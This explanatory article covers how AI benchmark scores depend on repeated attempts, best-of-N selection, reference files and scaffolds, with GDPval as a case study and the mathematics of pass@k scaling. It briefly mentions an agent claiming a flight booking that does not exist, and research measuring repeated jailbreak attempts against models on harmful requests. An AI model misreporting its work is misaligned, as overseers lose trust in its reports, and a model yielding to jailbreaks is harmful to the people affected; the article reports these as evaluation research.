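# Best-of-N sampling, reference files and reported AI capability

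## What a benchmark score depends on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a method of grading the results. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do, and they usually report one percentage per model. That percentage depends on both the model and the test conditions, including how many tries the model gets at each task and what material comes with it. Best-of-N sampling means drawing N answers to the same task and using a selection procedure to choose which one to submit. Reference files are the documents, spreadsheets, images and other files that accompany a task. Changing either can raise or lower a score even when the model stays the same.

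### From request to grade

In an invented example, a property manager asks for a spreadsheet of overdue rent in a building with twelve tenants, with late fees added as the lease provides. The request comes with a ledger of payments and a copy of the standard lease as reference files. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, describes tasks with the same parts: a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, meaning the finished piece of work.

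The model reads the request, opens the ledger, writes a short program to add up the missed payments, looks up the late-fee clause and saves a spreadsheet. A language model only produces text, so other software has to open the files and run the program. That software is called the scaffold, or harness, and a model that uses one to work in many steps is called an agent. An attempt is one complete run, from the request to a single deliverable. Papers also call it a trial, a run or a sample.

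A grader then decides whether the deliverable passes. Some graders are code, such as a check that the total in the spreadsheet equals $18,640. Others are AI models that apply written criteria, or human experts. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code is fast and gives the same verdict each time but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form, while experts set the standard of quality but are slow and expensive. The guide also distinguishes what an agent writes from what it achieves, since an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Graders can also be wrong, as when Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution served the customer better.

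The last step is an average. If a benchmark has 200 tasks and the model passes 130 of them, the score is 65%.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A second attempt at the rent task may well produce a different spreadsheet. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt gives the same answer every time.

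A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers inside the model. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

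Tools add further variation. A program may time out in one attempt and finish in the next, so the model has different output to respond to. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the combined effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They ran twelve combinations of model, temperature and scaffold ten times each on the full set, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and these small differences grew into different strategies.

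Across ten runs, the score of an unchanged combination varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied at temperature 0, where the model Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% with one of the scaffolds. DeepSWE-preview, a version of the same model with extra training in programming, did worse at temperature 0, solving 20.4% of the tasks on average, against 31.4% at temperature 1. An improvement of two or three points between two single runs may therefore be due entirely to chance.

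### One task, four attempts

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the rent task. In attempts 1 and 3, it gets the right total of $18,640. In attempt 2, it charges late fees from the first day, although the lease allows five days' grace, and gets $18,940. In attempt 4, it leaves out a tenant whose name has two spellings in the ledger and gets $17,440. These four spreadsheets can produce several different scores.

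| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt score (pass@1) | The average success rate of one attempt | 50% |
| Any-of-4 score (pass@4) | Whether at least one attempt succeeds | Success |
| All-of-4 score (pass^4) | Whether every attempt succeeds | Failure |
| Best-of-4 result | Whether the one attempt that a selector submits succeeds | Depends on the selector |

The any-of-4 score requires only that at least one of the four spreadsheets is correct, even if nobody knows which. Best-of-4 is more demanding because the property manager receives only one spreadsheet, which a selector has to choose. The selector can be a set of automated tests, an AI judge, a vote or a person.

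An oracle, a selector that has the correct answer, would always submit attempt 1 or attempt 3. Oracles are used mainly in tests, because someone who already has the correct total rarely needs the model. A majority vote submits the most common answer, which is correct here because $18,640 appears twice and each wrong total appears once. If attempt 4 had repeated attempt 2's mistake, the vote would have tied. An AI judge might detect the missing grace period in attempt 2 but still select attempt 4 for its tidy layout. A random selector would be right half the time, which is no better than a single attempt, and it takes four attempts instead of one.

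Across a whole benchmark, two models with the same single-attempt score can differ greatly on the other measures. Suppose two models both score 50%. One solves the same half of the tasks every time and none of the rest, so its any-of-4 and all-of-4 scores are also 50%. The other has an even chance of solving each task on any attempt, so in four attempts it will solve about 94% of the tasks at least once and about 6% every time. This difference matters to anyone deploying the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which a group of researchers submitted to the US standards agency NIST, points out that developers can target failures on a fixed set of tasks but not failures that vary from run to run.

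### The setup around the model

The scaffold in the rent example did little beyond opening files and running a program. Other scaffolds manage the model's context during a long run, have the model check its own work, or launch several attempts and choose among them. A test of an agent therefore always measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic notes. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites an extreme case from the report on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In one of the benchmark's environments, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. This result comes from a single environment and doesn't indicate the usual size of the effect.

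Less visible parts of the setup also affect the score. Because of three bugs in vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run models, fewer than 20% of the tool calls made by the model Kimi K2 succeeded. After repairs, 99.9% succeeded.

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. They can set a time limit or a token budget, which caps the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may read and write. Lambert reports that GPT-5.2 gained 6 to 15 points on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, when the time limits were three to five times longer. Under the shorter limits, unfinished work had counted as failure. He adds that comparisons between laboratories rarely control for token budgets, although more tokens tend to raise the score.

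Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts and a larger budget to bring out what a model can do. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers may prompt the model to split a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, place it in a scaffold, or have several copies criticise one another's work. They may also generate several responses and choose the best, so best-of-N sampling is a form of elicitation. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would. A tester who omits them may greatly underestimate a model's capability.

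Elicitation can also push a score too high. If testers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report, the prompts may suit only those tasks. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation and recommends separate tasks for tuning and for the final result. It also states that elicitation need not aim for the highest score a model can reach. Testers who want to know how a model performs in ordinary use need prompts and settings that resemble ordinary use.

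The protocol is the choice of materials, scaffold, budget, number of attempts, selector and grader. NAAIMES advises testers to document how they combine several attempts into one result, because an average, a majority vote and an any-of-N score measure different things.

### Three questions a score can answer

The single-attempt score estimates how likely a model is to do one piece of work well, provided that the files, instructions and tools in the test resemble those used in the actual work. If the model will do the same kind of work repeatedly without supervision, the all-of-N score is also useful. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

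A company that builds a product on the model may instead want to know how well the whole system will perform if it draws several attempts and submits one. The relevant figure is then the best-of-N score, measured with the selector the product will use. An oracle's score would be no use here. The answer should also include the cost of generating the extra attempts and choosing among them.

An any-of-N score, with a generous budget and careful elicitation, comes closest to measuring what a model can do at all. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses its any-of-3 score to measure capability in this sense and its all-of-3 score to measure reliability. The all-of-3 score was two to three times lower.

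One success proves that a model can do a task, but the model may also be able to do tasks it failed on every attempt, so even an any-of-N score can understate its capability. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes this point about samples with no successes, and adds that an any-of-N score neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. When a leading model fails all of 100 attempts at a task, Anthropic advises testers to suspect the task or the grader before the model.

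The ranking of models can depend on how repeated attempts are scored. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for several models that each attempted 507 tasks from business workflows twenty times. Kimi-K3 had the highest any-of-20 score, completing 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but it completed only 17.60% on every attempt. Claude Opus 5 had the highest all-of-20 score, at 47.53%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by single-attempt score, at 58.31%, and second by all-of-20 score, at 46.89%.

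In an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview with one scaffold had a single-attempt score of 34.4%, an any-of-5 score of 52.9% and an all-of-5 score of 15.5%. None of these is the model's true score, and mistaking one for another is misleading. A reader who takes 52.9% for the single-attempt score will expect the model to solve more than half of the tasks on one try, when it solves about a third. A product that draws five attempts and submits one could reach 52.9% only if it always picked a correct attempt when there was one. A reader who takes 34.4% for the model's limit underestimates by 18.5 points what it reached within five attempts.

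## GDPval: office tasks with files, four attempts and an AI judge

Most tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, come with reference files. In one experiment, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5 make four attempts at a task and used GPT-5 as a judge to choose which one to submit. The benchmark's headline results are averages over three attempts per task, without this best-of-4 selection.

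### The tasks and their reference files

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, usually five. This gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work, and every task went through at least three reviews. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI has released the requests and reference files for 220 of the tasks, five per occupation. The paper's headline results come from this public set, called the gold subset.

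The conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues shows a typical task. A concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a standard operating procedure for booking the club's lodgings. The request comes with two Word documents, one listing the reservation steps and the other containing screenshots to include. The result must be a formatted PDF that the club can print and hand to its staff. The model can't do this task without the files, because the club's booking steps are not general knowledge.

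About two-thirds of the tasks (67.7%) need at least one reference file. The files include spreadsheets, slide decks, photographs, audio, video and engineering drawings. In the paper's table of file counts, tasks have an average of 1.92 files and a median of one, and three-quarters have two or fewer.

The paper is inconsistent about the largest number of reference files in a task. Its main text gives a maximum of 17 for the public set and 38 for the full set, but the table, whose caption refers to the public set, also gives 38. The later version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, has the same mismatch. The table may describe the full set, in which case only the caption is wrong. Either way, tasks with dozens of files are rare.

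### Comparison with a professional's work

Operating procedures and slide decks have no answer key, so GDPval grades them by comparison. An expert in the occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks unlabelled deliverables, some by models and one by a human professional. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

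For the headline results, each model made three attempts at each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert found the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Because every attempt counts equally, this is a single-attempt score. An any-of-3 score from the same data would usually be higher.

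Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the original comparison, winning or tying in 47.6% of cases. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as "just over half" of the tasks, then changed it to "just under half" in the ICLR version. Newer models have since passed 50%, and the poster reports roughly 74% for the best one.

The models ran under different conditions. The researchers used Claude, Gemini and Grok through the companies' own apps, partly because Claude's app handled files more reliably than its API did. They gave OpenAI's models a web search tool, a tool for running code and a set of preinstalled software libraries. A difference between two companies' scores may therefore come partly from these apps and tools.

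A win rate also differs from a pass rate, since a deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". In another 23%, the new reviewer preferred GPT-5's work instead of the professional's.

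Such disagreement is common in GDPval. Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. Two graders choosing winners at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI offers an automated grader, built on GPT-5, that agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

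### A new prompt, web requests and best-of-4

Appearance seems to matter in GDPval. Many of GPT-5's losses came from obvious formatting errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% on Excel files, against 36% for GPT-5, and both models did much worse on plain text than on formatted files. The article's explanation is that graders can prefer a neatly laid-out file even when its content is no better. That is plausible, but it is unproven because the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations.

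Patwardhan and colleagues wanted to know how easily they could raise GPT-5's performance without further training. They wrote a long prompt that applies to office tasks in general. It bans an unusual hyphen character that displays badly on some computers, recommends fonts that work everywhere and limits the covering message to four sentences. Most of it concerns checks before submission. The model has to:

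- convert every page or slide into an image and look at it for cut-off, overlapping or unreadable text;
- write small programs that search for blank pages and misplaced graphics;
- compare the deliverable with the instructions in the request;
- open each file to make sure that it works, and repeat all the checks if it finds a formatting problem.

In the prompt, the researchers told the model that there was no time limit and asked it for a confidence rating from 0 to 100. They could have used this rating to choose among the model's attempts, but they relied on a judge instead.

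The researchers also changed the scaffold to let GPT-5's programs send GET requests, which fetch pages or files from the web. The programs ran in a container, an isolated environment on a server.

The other change to the scaffold was best-of-4 sampling. GPT-5 produced four submissions for the same task. A GPT-5 judge received the request, the reference files and all four submissions' files, and picked the submission it considered best. The judge did not have the professional's version to compare with the submissions.

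The changes eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs, and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The model looked at images of its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Its win rate against the human experts rose by 5 percentage points.

In a separate experiment, o3 gained up to 4.3 points and GPT-5 up to 6.1 when the researchers let them reason for longer. The prompt and scaffold together therefore had about as large an effect as a higher reasoning setting.

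Five points is also a modest difference for a test of this size. With a win rate near 40% and a single verdict on each of 220 tasks, the standard error of a score is about 3.3 points. Using several attempts and graders per task reduces this uncertainty, as does running both setups on the same tasks. The gain is probably real, but its size is less certain than the change in the model's behavior.

### Where the five points came from

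Patwardhan and colleagues give no separate figure for best-of-4, so it may account for much of the five-point gain or none of it. They credit the gain to prompting in the paper's main text, but the caption of the corresponding chart mentions both prompting and scaffolding, and the poster lists reasoning, prompting and scaffolding together.

To separate the effects, a test would run the old and new prompts with one attempt each and again with best-of-4, keeping web access the same throughout. Experts would also have to grade all four submissions to show how well the judge chooses. Its picks could then be compared with the average of the four, which is the expected result of a random choice, and with the best of the four, which a perfect judge would pick. Without those grades, a small gain could mean that the four submissions were about equally good or that the judge often missed the best one.

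Some of the other results are easier to explain. The rise in visual checks almost certainly comes from the prompt, which instructs the model to make them. A judge that sees only finished work can't cause the model to inspect it beforehand. The black squares probably also disappeared because of the prompt, which bans a character known to display badly. The cause of the improvement in PowerPoint files is less clear, because a judge that prefers tidy slides could have contributed.

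The judge was also GPT-5, the model that had done the work. In the ICLR version, the researchers added a footnote saying that models often favour their own responses. That bias matters most when a judge compares different models' work. Here all four submissions came from GPT-5, so a general preference for its style would not favour one over another. Shared mistakes are a more serious concern. If GPT-5 misreads a contract clause when writing a memo, it may misread the same clause when judging the memo and prefer the version with the error.

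The 66% agreement between the automated grader and the experts doesn't establish how good the selector was. Unlike the selector, the grader received a rubric, a list of criteria that experts had written for the task. The grader also compared a model's work with a professional's, while the selector chose among four submissions by the same model, which may be harder because they are likely to resemble each other more closely. For some tasks the selector may not have had full access to the work, since GPT-5 could not take audio files as direct input.

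The researchers wrote the prompt after seeing how GPT-5 failed on GDPval, and then reported its effect on GDPval. They state that they did not fit it to any particular question, and its advice about fonts and blank pages would be useful for most office work. But it targets the errors that one model made on one benchmark, so it might help less with a different model or a different mix of tasks. The researchers describe no separate set of tasks for developing the prompt, which NAAIMES recommends for this reason.

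### Shorter instructions with the same files

GDPval's requests are unusually complete. The experts who graded the work rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified and only 8% as underspecified. Employees often get vaguer assignments and have to work out what their manager wants and where to find the information.

To imitate this, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to about 42% of their original length in tokens. They removed directions such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the deliverable, but kept the files. In the rent example, the property manager would still send the ledger and the lease but would no longer mention that the late-fee clause is in the lease or describe the spreadsheet's columns.

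Human experts graded GPT-5's work on the shorter requests and found it worse. The model had particular trouble working out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier version of the public set for this experiment, so the win rates can't be compared directly with the headline results.

GDPval states in its abstract that "increased task context" improves performance. The low-context experiment varied the instructions and kept the files the same, so it supports only the conclusion that GPT-5 did better when the request explained how to use the material. GDPval does not show that adding more reference files raises scores.

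An experiment on that question would give a model the same request with different sets of files. Comparing GDPval tasks that have many files with tasks that have few would reveal little, because the tasks also differ in occupation, length and difficulty. The more informative files to vary are those that help without being essential, such as a finished example from last year, and irrelevant ones that the model has to ignore. Removing a necessary file, such as the ledger needed to calculate overdue rent, would lower the score only by making the task impossible.

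### GDPval-AA and current use

The best-known GDPval scores in 2026 come from GDPval-AA, a version run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses the 220 public tasks but works differently from the original. Under the current rules in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model makes one attempt per task in the company's own scaffold, Stirrup. The model can run commands, search the web, read web pages and, if it accepts image input, view images. It has up to 250 turns, each made up of one message and any tool calls. The reference files are in its working environment from the start. Artificial Analysis had to repair some of OpenAI's Office files first because LibreOffice could not open them.

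An AI judge then makes a blind comparison of submissions from two different models. For each comparison, the software draws the judge from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the request, all the reference files and both submissions. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini, which can process them directly. Using judges from three companies limits the influence of any one model's preferences, but no human expert takes part.

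| | GDPval headline results | GPT-5 with improved setup | GDPval-AA v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Three, averaged | Four, one submitted | One |
| Selector | None | GPT-5 | None |
| Compared with | A professional's work | A professional's work | Another model's work |
| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | One of three AI judges |
| Result | Share of wins and ties | Gain of 5 points in win rate | Elo rating |

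An Elo rating, which originated in chess, turns many pairwise results into one number per player. On the usual scale, a player with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Artificial Analysis fits the ratings with a statistical model that also accounts for the reliability of the judges. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, so the company fixes one rating as a reference point, currently DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

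In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error were about 25 points, so the order could be due to chance. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead would mean winning about 51% of comparisons.

Ratings from different versions of GDPval-AA are not comparable. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the first version, in which Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge and GPT-5.2 led with 1428 points. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a panel of judges, raised the limit from 100 turns to 250 and set human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 then reached 1818. On the usual scale, a lead of 818 points over the human baseline would mean winning about 99 comparisons in 100. This predicts how AI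 judges would choose, so it can't replace the human experts' verdicts in the original GDPval.

GDPval has also become less prominent in the overall rankings. In June, GDPval-AA had the largest weight, 20%, in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, has no GDPval result in its tables, but it gives a score on version 4.1.1 of the index, which still included GDPval-AA. That month Artificial Analysis (2026) began to give more weight to private tasks, so that developers could not tune their models to the test. Anyone can download GDPval's 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from version 5.0 of the index and now publishes it as a separate ranking.

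## How success rates grow with the number of attempts

If testers grade every attempt, they can use a few formulas to calculate how the any-of-N and all-of-N scores change as N grows. The change depends on how the model's successes are distributed across the tasks. OpenAI did not report grading every attempt in its best-of-4 experiment.

### One task

Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, so the result of one has no influence on the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

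any-of-N score = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the probability that every attempt succeeds is

all-of-N score = p^N.

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, but only a 0.16% chance of solving it all four times. If its chance on each attempt is 90%, the figures are 99.99% and 66%. If its chance is zero, more attempts don't help.

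The formulas apply only if each attempt starts over from the same materials. They don't apply if the model uses the results of earlier attempts, for example by repairing a program after reading its error messages. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes such methods from its analysis for this reason.

### A benchmark of 100 tasks

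For a whole benchmark, the any-of-N score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all tasks, and the all-of-N score is the average of p^N. Imagine a benchmark with 50 easy tasks (p = 0.9), 30 hard ones (p = 0.2) and 20 that the model can't do (p = 0). The expected number of tasks solved is then:

- with one attempt, 50 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 + 20 × 0 = 51;
- at least once in four attempts, 50 × 0.9999 + 30 × 0.5904 + 20 × 0 = 67.7;
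- in all four attempts, 50 × 0.6561 + 30 × 0.0016 + 20 × 0 = 32.9.

| Attempts (N) | Any-of-N score | All-of-N score | Any-of-N if every task had p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 60.3% | 41.7% | 76.0% |
| 4 | 67.7% | 32.9% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 17.4% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 79.7% | 6.1% | >99.9% |

Most of the rise in the any-of-N score comes from the 30 hard tasks. The model already solves 45 of the 50 easy tasks on a single attempt, so more attempts can add only five there. The 20 impossible tasks cap the score at 80%. The all-of-N score falls mainly because of the easy tasks, where the 10% chance of failure on each attempt adds up.

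The last column shows the result of a common mistake, putting the average success rate into the formula for a single task. This gives 94% for four attempts, when the correct figure is about 68%. The mistake amounts to assuming that the model solves each of the 100 tasks about half the time, in which case a second or third attempt would help a lot. In this benchmark, many of the extra attempts go to tasks that the model has already solved or will never solve.

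The shortcut always overestimates the any-of-N score, unless all tasks have the same p. The curve (1 − p)^N bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average over tasks with different success rates is higher than its value at the average rate, and the shortcut gives too few failures. It also underestimates the all-of-N score, giving 0.51^4 = 6.8% instead of the correct 32.9%.

### Estimating the score from recorded attempts

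In practice nobody knows p. A tester can run N attempts per task and count the tasks with at least one success, but the result varies a lot from one test to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made more attempts than they needed and used all of them. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, and n is at least N, they estimate the any-of-N score for that task as

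1 − (n − c choose N) / (n choose N)

where "n choose N" is the number of ways to pick N items out of n. The fraction is the share of groups of N attempts that contain only failures. Subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one success. The tester then averages the estimates over all tasks.

In the rent example, attempts 1 and 3 were right and attempts 2 and 4 were wrong. Four attempts form six pairs, and only the pair of 2 and 4 contains no success, so the estimated any-of-2 score is 5/6, or 83%. The corresponding estimate of the all-of-N score is (c choose N) / (n choose N). Only the pair of 1 and 3 contains two successes, so the estimated all-of-2 score is 1/6, or 17%.

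A simpler method puts the observed success rate c/n into the formula as p. For the rent task this gives 1 − 0.5^2 = 75%, which is lower than 83% because the calculation can count the same failed attempt twice in one pair. The method is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions differs from the true score. Suppose a task has p = 0.5, so the true any-of-2 score is 75%, and a tester makes two attempts. There is a 25% chance of no successes, a 50% chance of one and a 25% chance of two. For these outcomes the simpler method gives 0%, 75% and 100%, a weighted average of 62.5%. The estimate of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100%, a weighted average of 75%.

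Neither method reveals much about a task if every attempt failed, since a model with a 3% chance of success per attempt will fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

Kulal and colleagues used the any-of-N score for computer programs in 2019. It became widely known in 2021 through a paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and accepted a program if it passed automated tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

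The paper shows three of the problems, with single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula above, 100 attempts are almost certain to solve the second problem and have a 39% chance of solving the third. The best sampling temperature depended on the number of attempts. For one smaller model, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and only one of them has to be right. A model tuned for a high any-of-100 score may therefore do worse on a single attempt.

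*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports results for repeated attempts at SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result of any system at the time was 43%.

*Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) reports results on other tasks with up to 10,000 attempts. The success rate of Gemma-2B, a small model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. However, the MATH grader checked only the final answer, and a weak model has many chances to guess a small whole number in 10,000 attempts, so some of the 57% may be luck.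 On CodeContests, where a program has to pass tests, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts.

### Why success often follows a power law

On a single task, each further attempt multiplies the chance of having no success by the same factor, 1 − p. This is exponential decay, and it is fast. For whole benchmarks, researchers often find a much slower pattern called a power law, in which the share of unsolved tasks falls by a constant factor each time the number of attempts doubles. (They usually plot the negative logarithm of the any-of-N score, which is almost the same as the unsolved share once that share is small.)

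Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the mix of tasks. If a benchmark's success rates p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N, which is 1/(N + 1). So 9 attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1% and 999 leave 0.1%. If every task had p = 0.5 instead, 10 attempts would leave about 0.1% unsolved.

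Progress is slow because of the hardest tasks. After N attempts, the model has probably solved most of the tasks with p well above 1/N, and those left are mainly the ones with p around 1/N or lower. In the even mix, 1/N of the tasks have p below 1/N. For each of these, the chance that every attempt fails still falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but for the hardest it falls so slowly that thousands of attempts make little difference.

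More generally, if the density of tasks near p = 0 is close to C·p^(b−1) for some constants C and b, the unsolved share for large N is about C·Γ(b)·N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For the even mix, b and C are both 1, and the formula gives 1/N. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law in N can arise only if the density of tasks near p = 0 has this shape.

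They checked the explanation on Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems and on repeated attempts to jailbreak well-known models, meaning to get them to answer 159 harmful requests that they should refuse. For each problem or request, the chance of remaining unsolved fell exponentially with the number of attempts. The averages followed power laws, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its unsolved share fell faster than any power law, because every request eventually succeeded and no group of extremely hard ones slowed the average down. The 100-task example above doesn't follow a power law either, since its unsolved share levels off at 20%.

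The exponent b determines how many more attempts a given improvement takes. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown fitted the curve exp(−1.33·N^(−0.43)), which gives scores of about 26% for one attempt, 61% for 10, 83% for 100 and 93% for 1,000. Halving the negative logarithm of the score takes about five times as many attempts. On CodeContests, the same model's exponent was only 0.11, so halving it takes more than 500 times as many.

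### Forecasting beyond the attempts made

Ten thousand attempts per task are expensive, so researchers try to predict the score from fewer. Estimating p separately for each task fails because the estimate is zero for every task the model hasn't solved yet, which implies that the model will never solve it. Brown also tried describing the benchmark as a mixture of a few difficulty levels. When he fitted this mixture to scores for up to 100 attempts, its predictions for 10,000 were off by 22.6% on average. The curve with a power law in the exponent had an average error of 3.84%.

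Kazdan and colleagues criticise the usual method of fitting such curves, drawing a straight line through the scores on logarithmic axes. The scores for different N come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some scores are much more precise than others. A power law may also appear only at large N, beyond the range of the data. They instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and choose the curve that best fits the number of successes on each task. They also make more of the attempts on hard tasks, since these determine the score at large N. In their tests against 10,000 real attempts per task, this method was at least as accurate as the older ones.

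All such forecasts rest on an assumption about tasks that the model has rarely or never solved. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that testing more tasks can't replace this assumption. In the simplest case, the model attempts each task once. If it scores 51%, even a million tasks would not show whether it always solves the same tasks or has a 51% chance on each, because one attempt can't show how results on a task vary. Its any-of-4 score could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 94%.

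More attempts per task narrow the range. From n attempts per task, a tester can estimate the averages of p, p², p³, up to p^n. The formula for the any-of-N score, when multiplied out, contains powers of p up to p^N. So n attempts per task are enough to estimate the score for every N up to n, but for larger N they generally leave a range of possible values.

Singh and Singh calculated this range from the 10,000 attempts per task that Brown and colleagues released. They asked what a tester who made only 16 or 64 attempts per task could conclude about the success rate at 1,000 attempts, even with an unlimited supply of tasks in the same mix. GSM8K in the table is a set of school mathematics problems.

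| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts, from the full data | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

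With 16 attempts, the highest and lowest possible values for Llama-3-70B on MATH differ by a factor of more than 2,600. With 64 attempts the ranges are narrow, but this depends on the benchmark and on having unlimited tasks. A real test with 100 or 150 tasks leaves much more uncertainty. Singh and Singh also construct two benchmarks that would give identical results in a test with 64 attempts per task, even though the unsolved share follows a power law in one and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

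In the GSM8K data, one very hard problem made a forecast far too optimistic. Of the 127 problems, 126 had success rates above 0.2, and the last had a rate of 13 in 10,000. That problem accounted for nearly all the failures remaining after 1,000 attempts. A beta distribution fitted to results from 64 attempts predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, which is at least 85 times too low. A smooth curve that fits 126 fairly easy problems assigns almost no probability to a single extremely hard one. On the MATH and CodeContests data, the same method predicted somewhat too many failures.

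Singh and Singh recommend making at least N attempts per task to measure an any-of-N score directly. Anyone who reports a score for an N larger than the number of attempts made should give the range that the data allow and state that the forecast depends on the model used to make it.

### Scores between zero and full marks

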